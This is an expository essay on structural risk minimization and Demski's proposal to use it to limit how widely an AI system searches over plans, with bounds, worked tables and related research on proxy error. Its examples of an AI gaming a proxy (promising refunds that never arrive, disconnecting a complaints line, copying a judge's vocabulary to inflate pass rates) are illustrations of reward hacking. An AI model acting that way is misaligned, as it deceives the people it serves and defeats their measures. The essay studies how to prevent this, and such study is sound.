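# Structural risk minimization as a way to limit an AI system's search over plans

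## What structural risk minimization does in model selection

Structural risk minimization (SRM) is a rule for choosing a model from data. It comes from statistical learning theory, which studies when a model that fits past examples will also do well on new ones. A learner using SRM adds to each model's error on the data a penalty that grows with the size of the class of models searched, then picks the model with the smallest total. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced SRM in a 1974 book on pattern recognition and in companion papers (Gammerman and Vovk, *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography*, 2015).

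Structural risk minimization may also be useful outside model selection. An AI system that compares many plans may rank them by a measurable score that stands in for what people want. A wide search can then find plans that score well but aren't good. A penalty on the size of the search might limit this problem. Judging that idea starts with model selection, the setting for which Vapnik and Chervonenkis developed the rule.

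### Choosing by a noisy score

Suppose a club chooses one archer for a competition by letting every candidate shoot once and sending whoever shoots best. Seldin (2025) uses this case in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* to show what goes wrong when selection is based on noisy evidence. The result of the single shot is a proxy score, a measurable number that the club uses in place of the true value, which is the archer's average over many shots.

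Suppose an archery club fills one place by having each candidate shoot a single arrow, and a poor archer hits the bull's-eye one time in twenty. If five poor archers try out, the chance that at least one of them hits it is about 23 percent. If a hundred try out, the chance is over 99 percent, and a good archer who shoots an ordinary arrow that day loses the place to a lucky poor one. But if the club tries out only two or three people, there may be no good archer among them.

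In machine learning, models take the place of the archers. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, considers a program that sorts underwater photographs by whether they show a sea bass. Each candidate model is one way of sorting them. Its true error is the probability that it gets a new photograph wrong, which nobody can observe. Its measured error is the fraction it gets wrong of the photographs that people have already labelled. Error on past data serves as a proxy for error on future data, and unlike in archery, a low number is good.

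The simplest way to use this proxy is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the model in the class with the lowest measured error. Measured error is correct on average for a single model chosen before anyone looks at the data, but it is too low on average for the model ERM picks, because that model was selected for its low error on the same examples. When a model is selected because of chance features of the sample and does markedly worse on new data, statisticians call this overfitting.

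### The bound for a finite class

How badly can the measured error mislead? Let the class hold n models, and let the learner have m labelled examples, each independent of the others. Every prediction receives a loss between 0 and 1, so that a model's error is an average of numbers in that range. For one model, fixed beforehand, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard result about averages of independent, bounded quantities) limits the chance of a large discrepancy:

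P( |measured error − true error| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²)

With 200 examples and a 5 percent chance of failure, the two errors of that one model lie within about 0.10 of each other.

A learner who compares n models needs such a statement for all of them together, since the data decide which one wins. The union bound supplies it: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. Let δ be the total chance of failure the learner will accept, and allow each model a share δ/n. Setting 2 exp(−2mε²) equal to δ/n and solving for ε gives the size of the correction. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

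true error ≤ measured error + √( (ln n + ln(2/δ)) / 2m )

The selected model is one of the n models, so the inequality covers it however the learner chose it. The same argument limits the discrepancy in the other direction, so a good model cannot look much worse than it is. Seldin also gives a slightly tighter one-sided version, with 1/δ in place of 2/δ.

The term ln n corrects for the search. In the 1960s some colleagues of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, including distinguished ones, thought no correction was necessary, because a probabilistic statement true of every rule must also be true of the rule the algorithm chose. Gammerman and Vovk report that Chervonenkis, in an argument in 1965, compared looking for the best rule to visiting a venereal clinic in Moscow. The chance that a random person in Moscow has syphilis is tiny, but it is much higher in the clinic, even though the clinic is also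 in Moscow.

The correction grows slowly with the number of models because it depends on that number's logarithm. With 200 examples and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.16 for a thousand models and 0.21 for a million. Quadrupling the number of examples halves it. The bound is still of little use when the class is rich enough. Seldin imagines predicting from a student's number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day, using the class of all possible assignments. If there are 2m students and the learner sees m of them, the class has 2^(2m) members, and at least one fits the sample perfectly. On the unseen students, who make up at least half, that model does no better than chance, so its expected true error is at least 1/4 while its measured error is zero. The correction exceeds 0.8, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

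The simplest measure of a class's richness, or capacity, is the logarithm of the number of models in it. This count overstates richness when many models are nearly identical and do well by chance on the same samples, and it fails for infinite classes. For those, Vapnik and Chervonenkis used what is now called the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Capacity in this sense need not correspond to the number of adjustable parameters. Sterkenburg cites the class of sine curves, which has one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

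The probability in "with probability at least 1 − δ" applies to the procedure before the data come in. As Sterkenburg points out, it takes a further step of reasoning to conclude, after seeing the sample, that this particular model's true error is probably low. Statisticians have more than one account of that step.

### The rule and its guarantee

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) does not specify which class of models to search. A small class needs only a small correction to the training error, but even its best model may be poor. A large class probably contains a better model, but that model is harder to find. A learner who knew the right class size in advance could simply apply ERM to that class.

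SRM is for a learner who does not know which class of models to use. Before seeing the data, the learner defines a sequence of nested classes, each containing the one before, such as polynomials of rising degree or decision trees of growing depth. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* gives the example of neural networks with more and more units in a hidden layer. The learner then uses the data to choose both a class and a model within it.

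For that to work the bound must hold in all the classes at once, so the learner divides δ among them. Class k receives a weight w_k, the weights add up to at most 1, and the class may fail with probability w_k δ. Seldin describes δ as a "confidence budget", which is apt, since precision given to one class is no longer available to another. A second union bound, this time over classes, keeps the total chance of failure at δ. The capacity penalty for a class of n_k models is then

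penalty_k = √( (ln n_k + ln(2/(w_k δ))) / 2m )

With three classes, each weight can be 1/3. The weights cannot all be equal for an infinite sequence of classes, and a common choice is w_k = 6/(π²k²), which sums to 1. A model that belongs to several classes receives the smallest of their penalties, normally that of the first class in which it appears. Vapnik calls the sum of measured error and penalty the "guaranteed risk", and SRM selects the model with the lowest guaranteed risk.

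Sutherland (2024), in *Nonuniform Learning*, writes the search as a loop, which runs as follows when the lowest possible loss is zero:

1. Find the model with the lowest measured error in the current class, starting from the smallest.
2. Add the penalty for that class. If the total is lower than every earlier total, keep this model as the best so far.
3. Look at the penalties of the classes still to come. If even the smallest of them exceeds the best total so far, stop and return the best model.
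4. Otherwise move to the next class and repeat.

The test in step 3 is safe because measured error cannot be negative, so once the penalties alone are too high, no model in the later classes can be selected.

The guarantee for the chosen model takes three short steps. Compare it with any other model h*, and let k* be the first class that contains h*. With probability at least 1 − δ:

- The chosen model's true error is at most its measured error plus its penalty, by the bound.
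- That total is at most the measured error of h* plus penalty_k*, because SRM picked the lowest total.
- The measured error of h* is at most its true error plus penalty_k*, by the bound in the other direction.

So the true error of SRM's choice exceeds that of h* by at most twice penalty_k*. This holds for any model h*, including the best one in the whole sequence. Statisticians call this an oracle bound because the learner does not know which class holds the best model and so cannot compute the bound.

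If the learner knew the right class, k*, in advance, it could run ERM on that class alone. The guarantee would be the same, except with δ in place of w_k* δ. Not knowing the class therefore adds ln(1/w_k*) under the square root. With the weights 6/(π²k²), this is 2 ln k* + 0.5, or about 5.1 for the tenth class, which is roughly the effect of searching 160 times as many models. Sutherland concludes that with many more examples than ln k*, the learner loses almost nothing by not knowing the class. However, the number of examples needed to come close to the best model depends on where that model is in the sequence, so the learner cannot calculate it beforehand.

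### An example with three classes

Suppose there are m = 200 examples and three nested classes of 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000 models, whose lowest measured errors are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.12. Splitting δ = 0.05 equally among the classes allows each class's bound to fail with probability at most 0.05/3, so ln(2/(w_k δ)) = ln 120, or about 4.79.

| Models in class | Best measured error | Penalty | Bound on true error |
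|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.133 | 0.333 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.171 | 0.321 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12 | 0.216 | 0.336 |

ERM over all the classes selects the model with measured error 0.12, from the largest class, while SRM selects the one with 0.15, from the middle class. Going from ten models to a thousand lowers the measured error by 0.05 and raises the penalty by only 0.038. Going from a thousand to a million lowers the error by another 0.03 but raises the penalty by 0.045.

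The stopping test is never met here, because the largest class has a penalty of 0.216, which is below the best total of 0.321. The learner could skip a further class without searching it only if that class had roughly 10^16 models or more. If the learner had known from the start to search only the thousand models, the bound would have been 0.313, so not knowing this raised the bound by 0.008.

More data would change the choice. If the measured errors stayed the same, SRM would select from the smallest class if there were fewer than about 115 examples and from the largest if there were more than about 440. The penalty limits the search to what the evidence can support, so it favors small classes less as the number of examples grows.

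The last column gives upper bounds on true error, and they differ only slightly. SRM selects the model with the lowest bound, so the winner among the million models may still have the lowest true error of the three. With 200 examples, the guarantee SRM provides is weak.

### Loose bounds and practical substitutes

Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound hold for every distribution of examples, including the worst, so they overstate the risk of overfitting for most real problems. A learner who minimizes an overcautious bound will favour simple models too strongly. Sutherland objects that the method's performance then depends on how good people are at theoretical analysis, and would prefer an algorithm that works well regardless. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) calls SRM a cornerstone of the theory but says that practitioners rarely use it, often preferring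 validation, which compares candidate models on data held back from training.

Structural risk minimization is used today mostly in the form of regularization, which adds to the measured error a term that grows with some measure of complexity. Vapnik shows the link for neural networks by defining each class as the networks whose weights (their internal parameters) stay below some overall size, with a higher limit for each successive class. For a convex loss, finding the best network within a class amounts to minimizing the measured error plus a multiple of the squared size of the weights, which is called weight decay.

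He also reports results on handwritten and printed digits from the US postal service, with 9,709 training examples and 2,007 test examples. A five-layer network trained by ERM misread 5.1 percent of the test digits. With the same architecture, a special form of weight decay lowered the error rate to 4.1 percent, and smoothing the input images lowered it to 3.95 percent. People misread about 2.5 percent. The comparison is decent evidence that limiting capacity helps, but it does little to support the exact penalty in the bound, because weight decay replaces that penalty with a multiplier that someone has to choose.

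### Weights on single models

The classes can be as small as one model each. Then n_k = 1, the term ln n_k vanishes, and the penalties differ only because the models' weights differ. After splitting off the part that depends only on δ and is the same for every model, Sutherland gets the penalty √( ln(1/weight) / 2m ). One way to set the weights is by description length. Each model is written as a string of zeros and ones, in a language where no complete description is the beginning of another, and a model of length b bits gets the weight 2^(−b). Kraft's inequality ensures that these weights add up to at most 1. With 200 examples, a model that takes 10 bits to describe has a penalty of about 0.13, and one that takes 100 bits has a penalty of about 0.42. The choice of language is free, so anyone can abuse it by inventing a language in which a favourite model has a very short description. Sutherland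 compares the remedy to a rule on a website for programming contests, where entrants must write the shortest program for a task and may not use a language created after the contest began. Sterkenburg also concludes that description length is not a robust measure of how simple a model is, and philosophers disagree about what, if anything, justifies one ordering of models over another.

### What the guarantee assumes

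The mathematics above rests on four conditions, and the guarantee lapses if any of them fails.

- The examples are independent. If a single coin flip settled the outcome of all 200 at once, they would carry no more information than one, and their average would never approach the true mean.
- New cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Seldin mentions a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter, where its accuracy may change dramatically. Collecting more newspaper articles would shrink the penalty without making the model any better at tweets.
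- The loss has known limits. For losses between a and b, the correction from Hoeffding's inequality grows in proportion to b − a. Without a ceiling, a sample can miss the cases that matter most: a loss of one million that occurs once in 10,000 cases adds 100 to the average, and 200 examples will contain no instance of it about 98 percent of the time.
- The learner fixes the classes and their weights before seeing the data. Otherwise one could find a complicated model that fits the sample perfectly, declare it a class of its own with a large weight, and have SRM select it at almost no penalty. Sterkenburg discusses this manoeuvre, which philosophers call the subfamily problem. The formula would still produce a number, but Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a model chosen independently of the examples, so nothing would stand behind it.

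## The proposal to apply the rule to an AI system's policies

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, proposed using the rule to choose how an AI system acts. The proposal appears in *Structural Risk Minimization*, a short post on the forum LessWrong dated 7 June 2015.

Demski wanted an agent that stays safe even when the quantity it maximizes isn't quite what its designers want. He treats the danger as a case of the optimizer's curse, in which the option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose estimate is too high. Overfitting is the same problem in machine learning, where there are practical remedies such as early stopping, which ends training before the model fits its sample too closely. Demski suggests SRM as a similar remedy for an agent's choice of policy (a rule that gives an action for each situation). He calls the fit between the two subjects "admittedly somewhat unnatural"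 and offers the idea to see whether the direction is worth pursuing.

### Policies in place of models

The system receives m moral problems, each labelled with the correct decision. A problem might consist of a record of what the system has sensed, followed by two possible motor commands, and a policy answers by picking one of the two. A wrong answer counts as an error of 1 and a right answer as 0. The proxy score is the policy's average error on the labelled problems, while the goal is a low expected error over the whole distribution from which the problems come. With these substitutions, the bound for a finite class of models applies unchanged to a finite class of policies.

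To get nested classes, Demski imagines every policy as a computer program and lists the programs in lexicographic order, so that the first class holds the first program, the second class the first two, and so on. (The order depends on the programming language, which is arbitrary.) The program at position j then has the penalty

√( (ln j + ln(2/δ)) / 2m )

Demski describes this as a soft version of early stopping. The search has no fixed end, but a program further down the list must make fewer errors to be selected. With 200 labelled problems and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.12 for the tenth program and 0.21 for the millionth, so the millionth beats the tenth only if it gets at least 18 fewer problems wrong. With 20,000 problems, an advantage of less than one percentage point in error rate is enough.

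The post's main idea is that the system "limits its own optimization power based on the amount of such knowledge", meaning knowledge of what people want. Rearranging the bound shows how much optimization a given amount of knowledge allows. If the measured and true errors may differ by at most ε, the system can compare up to (δ/2)·exp(2mε²) policies using m labelled problems. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, it can compare three policies with a thousand labelled problems, about 550 with two thousand, and about 10^20 with ten thousand. Every 139 additional problems double the number of policies.

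A much later formal result supports the general idea that the amount of optimization should match the available knowledge. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that knows its environment and maximizes a proxy for its designer's preferences, and they measure how many bits of information the proxy carries about those preferences. A robot controlled by an untrained network falls over, which is useless but harmless. A very capable robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Under conditions that formalize this contrast, they prove that a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large number of bits, and that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. The theorem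 doesn't establish Demski's formula, because it concerns limits on capability and involves no penalty for a policy's place in a list.

### Dividing δ among the programs

Demski's formula has an easily repaired gap, because it uses the same δ for every class in an infinite sequence. Under his penalty, the chance that the measured error of program j is off by more than the penalty is at most δ/j. The union bound adds these chances up to δ(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit. For δ = 0.05, the sum reaches 0.72 after a million programs and passes 1 after about 270 million, at which point the bound guarantees nothing.

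Sutherland's weights, 6/(π²i²), solve the problem because they sum to 1. Class i contains i programs, so the quantity under the square root changes from

ln i + ln(2/δ)

to

ln i + 2 ln i + ln(π²/6) + ln(2/δ) = 3 ln i + 0.5 + ln(2/δ)

The repair multiplies the logarithm by three and adds a small constant. Giving each program its own class produces a smaller penalty, with 2 ln j + 0.5 + ln(2/δ) for program j. The post's argument still holds with this correction, though the numbers are somewhat worse. At δ = 0.05, the corrected penalty needs at most twice as many labelled problems as the original to shrink to the same size. For the millionth program and 200 problems, the penalty is 0.28 instead of 0.21.

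### How many labelled cases the rule demands

How much would people have to label for a system with a realistic range of plans? A plan here is any course of action the system could take, whether a fixed sequence of actions or a policy. For a single class of n plans fixed in advance, which needs no weights, solving the bound for m gives

m = ( ln n + ln(2/δ) ) / 2ε²

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is 200 × (ln n + 3.69).

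| Class of plans, with 20 possible actions | Number of plans | ln n | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plan, chosen beforehand | 1 | 0 | 740 |
| Fixed sequences of 50 steps | 10^65 | 150 | 31,000 |
| Fixed sequences of 100 steps | 10^130 | 300 | 61,000 |
| Policies over 1,000 situations | 10^1301 | 2,996 | 600,000 |

Each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by 20, which adds ln 20, or about 3, to its logarithm and requires about 600 more labelled cases. Capacity therefore grows in proportion to the length of the plan, while the number of plans grows exponentially. The same holds for policies, with the number of situations in place of the number of steps. A policy must specify an action for every situation that could arise, including those the system will never meet, so policies over 1,000 situations need about twenty times as many cases as sequences of 50 steps.

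At one case a minute, 600,000 cases would take one person 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, which a large company could pay for. It would be harder to make each case provide a score for every plan in the class. In Demski's two-way problems, the correct answer is enough to tell whether each policy was right. For sequences of 50 steps, judging only the sequence that the system tried isn't enough. The person would have to supply a way to tell whether each of the 10^65 possible sequences would have been right in that case.

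These figures are enough for the guarantee, but learning may take far fewer cases. Suppose the 1,000 situations are equally common, each has one right action, and the labels are never wrong. A system that only memorized the labels would have an expected error of at most 5 percent after about 3,000 random cases, because it would have seen about 95 percent of the situations. The bound's figure is 200 times as large because it covers the worst case.

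Demski remarks that the bounds are not very good once the set of policies is large enough to be useful. Researchers have since obtained better bounds for some very large models. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a bound that weights each model by its compressed length, and guarantees that the models predict text better than random guessing. The bounds of that time counted each document as a data point, and they required changes to training that made the models produce poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) instead counts each token (a word or part of a word), and extends such guarantees to models with 70 billion parameters.

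A rich class is therefore not an absolute obstacle if its better members compress well and there is enough data. But a language model's labels cost almost nothing because they are the next words of existing texts, while correct decisions in moral problems have to come from people. If programs are weighted by length, as in Sutherland's account, and ε and δ stay the same, a 1,000-byte policy would need about 1.1 million such decisions.

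### The limits Demski admits

The first limitation is that later problems must come from the same fixed distribution as the labelled ones, an assumption that Demski says "does not really make sense". An agent's actions can also change which problems it faces later, whereas a classifier's output for one photograph has no effect on the next photograph.

The second is that learning ends when the system selects a policy. People could add labelled examples while it runs, if that were safe, but this would still be very different from learning from its surroundings. The selected policy could itself be a rule for learning, though Demski thinks this would take far too many training examples. The arithmetic above supports this if policies are tables of responses. A policy that reacts to its last three observations, each with ten possible values, covers 1,000 situations. A fourth observation increases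 this to 10,000 and raises the number of labelled cases required to 6 million. A learning rule written as a short program would have a much smaller penalty, but the labelled cases would then have to include long histories in which the program had something to learn.

The only comment on the post addresses the problem of the fixed distribution. The commenter proposes a statistical test to check whether the unlabeled problems the system now faces could come from the same distribution as the problems used in training. If the test finds a difference, the system alerts a human and asks for labels on the new problems. If it finds none, the commenter expects the old guarantee to more or less hold. The test's significance level controls how often it raises a false alarm. The commenter had not worked out the mathematics.

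The weak step is inferring that the distributions are not very different because the test found no difference. Suppose one new problem in a hundred is of a kind absent from training. There is a 37 percent chance that a batch of 100 new problems contains none of that kind, in which case no test on the batch could detect the change. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, note that even in simple settings, testing whether two distributions are close can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features describing each case.

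Klivans and colleagues also show how to avoid much of that burden. Their learner either rejects the new data or accepts it and supplies a classifier. If it accepts, the classifier has low error on the new data with high probability. If the new data follow the training distribution, the learner must accept with high probability. It only has to detect shifts that matter for the functions it is learning. One method averages products of a few features at a time, rejects the new data if these averages differ from those of the training distribution, and otherwise fits a polynomial to the labelled data. It runs efficiently for several common classes, including small decision trees, when the training distribution has a simple known form. For some other classes, they prove that any such learner needs far more time than ordinary learning does.

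So the comment's proposal can work for suitable classes of policies, but a learner cannot tell from unlabelled problems whether the right answers have changed. If a request was harmless in training and has since become dangerous, the training and test problems look identical. Klivans and colleagues account for this by including in their error bound the lowest sum of training error and test error that any one function in the class achieves. They prove that no learner of this kind can avoid an error of that order.

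The test also doesn't help much when a single mistake is irreversible. Demski's measure counts every wrong decision as 1, whether it causes a minor inconvenience or a death, and bounds only the average. A policy with a true error of 5 percent has a 92 percent chance of making at least one mistake in 50 independent decisions. By the time a policy fails a test on a batch of problems, the system may already have acted on some of them.

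An agent is safer if it asks before acting. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, analyze an agent that can query a mentor in each round and tries to maximize its chance of getting through all the rounds without a catastrophe. In the worst case, an agent that doesn't query the mentor constantly is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. But if the mentor's policy comes from a known class of limited capacity, an action that is safe in one case is nearly as safe in similar cases, and the inputs are not too concentrated, the agent can come arbitrarily close to the mentor's safety while asking less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same principle, with an agent that acts alone when the current state is close to relevant ones it has already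 asked about and otherwise asks. This fixes the weakest part of the comment's proposal, but it requires a mentor who is available whenever something unfamiliar comes up.

### Limiting the reward functions instead of the plans

SRM can also restrict what a system learns about people's goals. Inverse reinforcement learning uses an expert's demonstrations to infer a reward function, which assigns a number to each state and action. *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization* (Qu, He and colleagues, 2023) arranges possible reward functions in nested classes and chooses both a class and a function within it. If the expert's policy is already the best one for a candidate reward function, small changes to the policy shouldn't raise the reward. The method therefore bases its measured error on the gradient, the rate at which such changes would alter the reward.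 The penalty is a bound on the class's Rademacher complexity, a measure of capacity based on how well its functions can match random plus and minus signs.

Qu and colleagues tried the method on a simulated control task whose true reward depended on the squares of the state and the action. The first of their five classes contained only linear terms, the second added squares of the state, the third added squares of the action, and the last two added cubes. They used 1,000 demonstrations and averaged over 50 runs. The measured error fell up to the third class and then changed little, while the penalty kept rising, so the third class had the lowest total. A few runs selected the first or second class instead. The experiment shows that the method can find the right class when one of the candidates contains the true reward, but nobody can assume that any candidate contains a reward that matches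 human preferences.

Limiting reward functions is different from limiting plans. Suppose a system learns that its reward falls with each complaint a company receives. This is among the simplest reward functions, so its penalty would be tiny. But a planner that can consider every plan could get the maximum reward by disconnecting the complaints line. Demski's penalty applies to the policy itself, so that plan would be chosen only if it still scored best after counting its place in the list and its errors on the labelled problems.

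Restricting the reward functions reduces the number of policies that can result. In a known environment, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, each reward function leads to one best policy, so a thousand reward functions lead to at most a thousand policies. If people then tested those policies on labelled cases, the bound would include only the logarithm of a thousand. But each policy would still be selected by a search through the whole option space, the set of all plans open to the system. The guarantee that Qu and colleagues prove covers only how well a reward function accounts for the expert's behavior. Demonstrations by an expert who never thought of disconnecting the line provide little evidence about what would happen if the system disconnected it.

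## Finding out what kind of error the proxy makes

Demski's rule assumes that every label is correct, so its capacity penalty covers only the error that comes from having too little data. A proxy score can also be wrong in a way that more data won't fix, so anyone who applies the rule needs to know how much of the proxy's error is of each kind.

Suppose a company lets an AI system choose how to handle complaints, and scores each plan by the average rating that m customers give at the end of the conversation. The company wants the complaints resolved. One plan is to promise every customer a refund that never arrives. If m is five, luck could push this plan's score well up or down. Raising m to five million removes the effect of luck, but the score is still far too high because customers give their ratings before they find out that the refund isn't coming.

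The gap between score and value therefore has two parts:

proxy score − true value = (proxy score − long-run score) + (long-run score − true value)

A plan's long-run score is the average it would get from unlimited ratings of the same kind. Sampling error is the difference between the proxy score and this long-run score, and systematic error is the difference between the long-run score and the true value. Collecting more ratings shrinks only the sampling error. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a related split for rewards learned from people's choices, with a true component and a spurious one that the training data happened to reward. The spurious component can dominate as optimization gets more aggressive.

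Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is mainly about systematic error. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe several ways this happens. A wind gauge may read too low in winds faster than it was built for, so readings from ordinary weather mislead about storms. Building enough windmills in one place changes the wind that the builder measured beforehand. In a story from colonial India, people bred cobras to collect the reward for dead ones. Collecting more of the same data would not have helped in any of these cases.

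A fresh sample can reveal sampling error. If the winning plan's score drops on new cases, luck had inflated the old score. If it doesn't drop, the systematic error could still be any size, and someone has to measure the true value another way, for instance by phoning the customers a month later. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which one language model judged the reasons another gave for its answers. A change to the prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by copying vocabulary that the judge rewarded. The system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same, and scoring new inputs with the same judge would not have revealed the problem.

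### More data can make the choice worse

The capacity penalty goes to zero as the number of labelled cases grows, regardless of how accurate the labels are. If people make the same mistake when labelling every case of some kind, the bound still holds, but it only limits how often a policy disagrees with the labels, so a policy that makes the same mistake looks good.

As an example, a class of 10 policies is nested inside a class of a million, with δ = 0.05 split equally between them. The best policy in the small class disagrees with 20 percent of the labels and is wrong in 20 percent of cases. The large class contains an exploit, a policy that scores well because of a flaw in the proxy. It disagrees with only 12 percent of the labels but is wrong in 60 percent of cases. The example assumes that each policy's measured error equals its long-run rate of disagreement with the labels.

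| Labelled cases | Total for the small class | Total for the large class | True error of SRM's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.329 | 0.333 | 0.20 |
| 250 | 0.316 | 0.311 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 0.218 | 0.150 | 0.60 |

With more than about 220 cases, SRM selects the exploit, and each additional case makes the guarantee look better. With fewer cases, the penalty happened to protect the company because it kept the search out of the class that contained the exploit.

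*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives more precise advice about how fast to widen a search when the proxy has sampling error. It studies a system that learns its proxy from M comparisons between pairs of responses. The system can then use best-of-N, which draws N candidates from a base policy (a trusted starting policy) and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The paper assumes that each response has its own true value, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. The best of that many normal values lies roughly σ√(2 ln(2pM)) above the mean, so no method can gain much more than this from the data. Searching further is useless, and the paper concludes that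 ln N should grow in step with ln(pM), which means that the number of candidates should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

This is far stricter than Demski's limit, which lets the number of policies grow exponentially with the number of labelled problems. The two differ because a labelled problem in Demski's setting tests every policy at once, while a comparison in this model gives no information about responses outside the pair.

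In the experiments, a language model with 70 billion parameters supplied the preferences and also graded the results. Proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the search used up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest proxy, a formula based on √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best gain reached, compared with 80.3 percent for one based on √M. Plain ln M explained 99.0 percent, so the two logarithmic forms are hard to tell apart with these data. The pattern persisted when the researchers added enough random noise to reverse about a third of the labels.

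Random mistakes like these average out. The experiments did not include labellers who all make the same mistake, because the model that supplied the preferences also defined what counted as good. If the labellers were biased, a company that followed the advice would widen its search as it collected more data, even though the extra data would not reduce the bias.

### An inequality that holds for any error

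Part of SRM survives even when the error is systematic. Let V(p) be the true value of plan p and U(p) its proxy score. Within some class of plans, let a be the plan with the highest proxy score, which the system picks, and let b be the plan with the highest true value. Let p* be the best plan anywhere. The loss from picking a is

V(p*) − V(a) = [V(p*) − V(b)] + [V(b) − V(a)]

The difference V(p*) − V(b) is the approximation cost, the true value lost because the best plan lies outside the class. The rest of the loss can be written as

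V(b) − V(a) = [V(b) − U(b)] + [U(b) − U(a)] + [U(a) − V(a)]

U(b) − U(a) cannot be positive, because a has the highest proxy score in the class. The other two brackets are each at most the largest gap between U and V in the class. Therefore

loss in true value ≤ approximation cost + 2 × largest gap in the class

*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a planner with an inaccurate model of its environment, where U is a policy's value in the model and V is its value in the real environment. In the paper's experiments, such planners did better when they searched a restricted set of policies. The proof doesn't depend on data or probability, so it applies to any proxy. As nested classes grow, the approximation error can only fall or stay the same, and the largest gap can only rise or stay the same. The trade-off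 behind SRM therefore exists whatever causes the proxy's error.

The formula for the penalty does not carry over. When the gap comes only from estimating the environment with n samples of each action in each state, Arumugam and colleagues bound the second term by

(2R / (1 − γ)²) × √( ln(2 × states × actions × policies / δ) / 2n )

R is the largest reward for one step, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. The square root is the familiar one from model selection. The factor in front of it is large because a mistake about one step affects everything after it. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 200 times the most reward the planner could ever collect. The whole expression still goes to zero as n grows.

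No such formula exists for systematic error, because the number of plans has no fixed relation to the size of the gap. A plan like the false refund can appear in a class of two plans and be absent from a class of a million honest replies. If someone could set a ceiling G_k on the systematic gap in each class k, SRM would work again with penalty_k + G_k in place of penalty_k, and the three-step proof of its guarantee would hold without changes. In the example above, a ceiling of 0.48 for the large class would raise the exploit's total to at least 0.60, so SRM would never select it, regardless of the number of labels. But setting the ceiling requires knowledge of the plans and the proxy.

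The proof also shows that some errors do no harm. The value lost within the class is at most the error in the chosen plan's score minus the error in the best plan's score. If the proxy overrates every plan by the same amount, these errors cancel. Wahi makes the same point about best-of-N, where a constant error doesn't change the ranking of the candidates.

### How far to search depends on the shape of the error

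The inequality gives an upper limit on the loss, and a wider search can do much better than that limit suggests. Suppose that the true values of plans drawn from the base policy follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the proxy adds an independent error with the same distribution. On average, half of any score is then true value and half is error. The best-scoring of 16 candidates has an average score of 2.50 and an average true value of 1.25. With 1,000 candidates, these averages rise to 4.58 and 2.29. The overestimate grows as the search widens, but the chosen plan also gets better on average. Capping the search at 16 candidates would therefore give up almost half of the true value obtained with 1,000, without protecting against any loss.

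Now suppose one plan in 1,000 is an exploit, with the highest proxy score and a true value of −20. The system picks an exploit whenever one is among the candidates.

| Candidates (N) | Chance of drawing an exploit | Expected true value without exploits | Expected true value with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.8% | 1.01 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.25 | 0.91 |
| 32 | 3.2% | 1.46 | 0.79 |
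| 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | −11.8 |

A cap of about 16 is now close to ideal. If only one plan in a million were an exploit, the best cap would be several thousand. The right search breadth depends on how rare the exploits are and how much harm they do, and the SRM penalty includes neither number. Ordinary testing may not reveal these numbers either, since a random sample of 200 plans has an 82 percent chance of containing no exploit.

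The same pattern can appear without enormous harm. Wahi computes best-of-N exactly for five possible outputs whose scores and true values all lie between 0 and 1. The proxy gives its top score to an output that the base policy produces once in 200 draws and that is worth only 0.1. Expected true value starts at 0.31, peaks at 0.68 with eight candidates and then falls towards 0.10. With a different proxy, which overrates the most common output, expected true value falls as soon as the system compares two candidates, so the system does best without searching.

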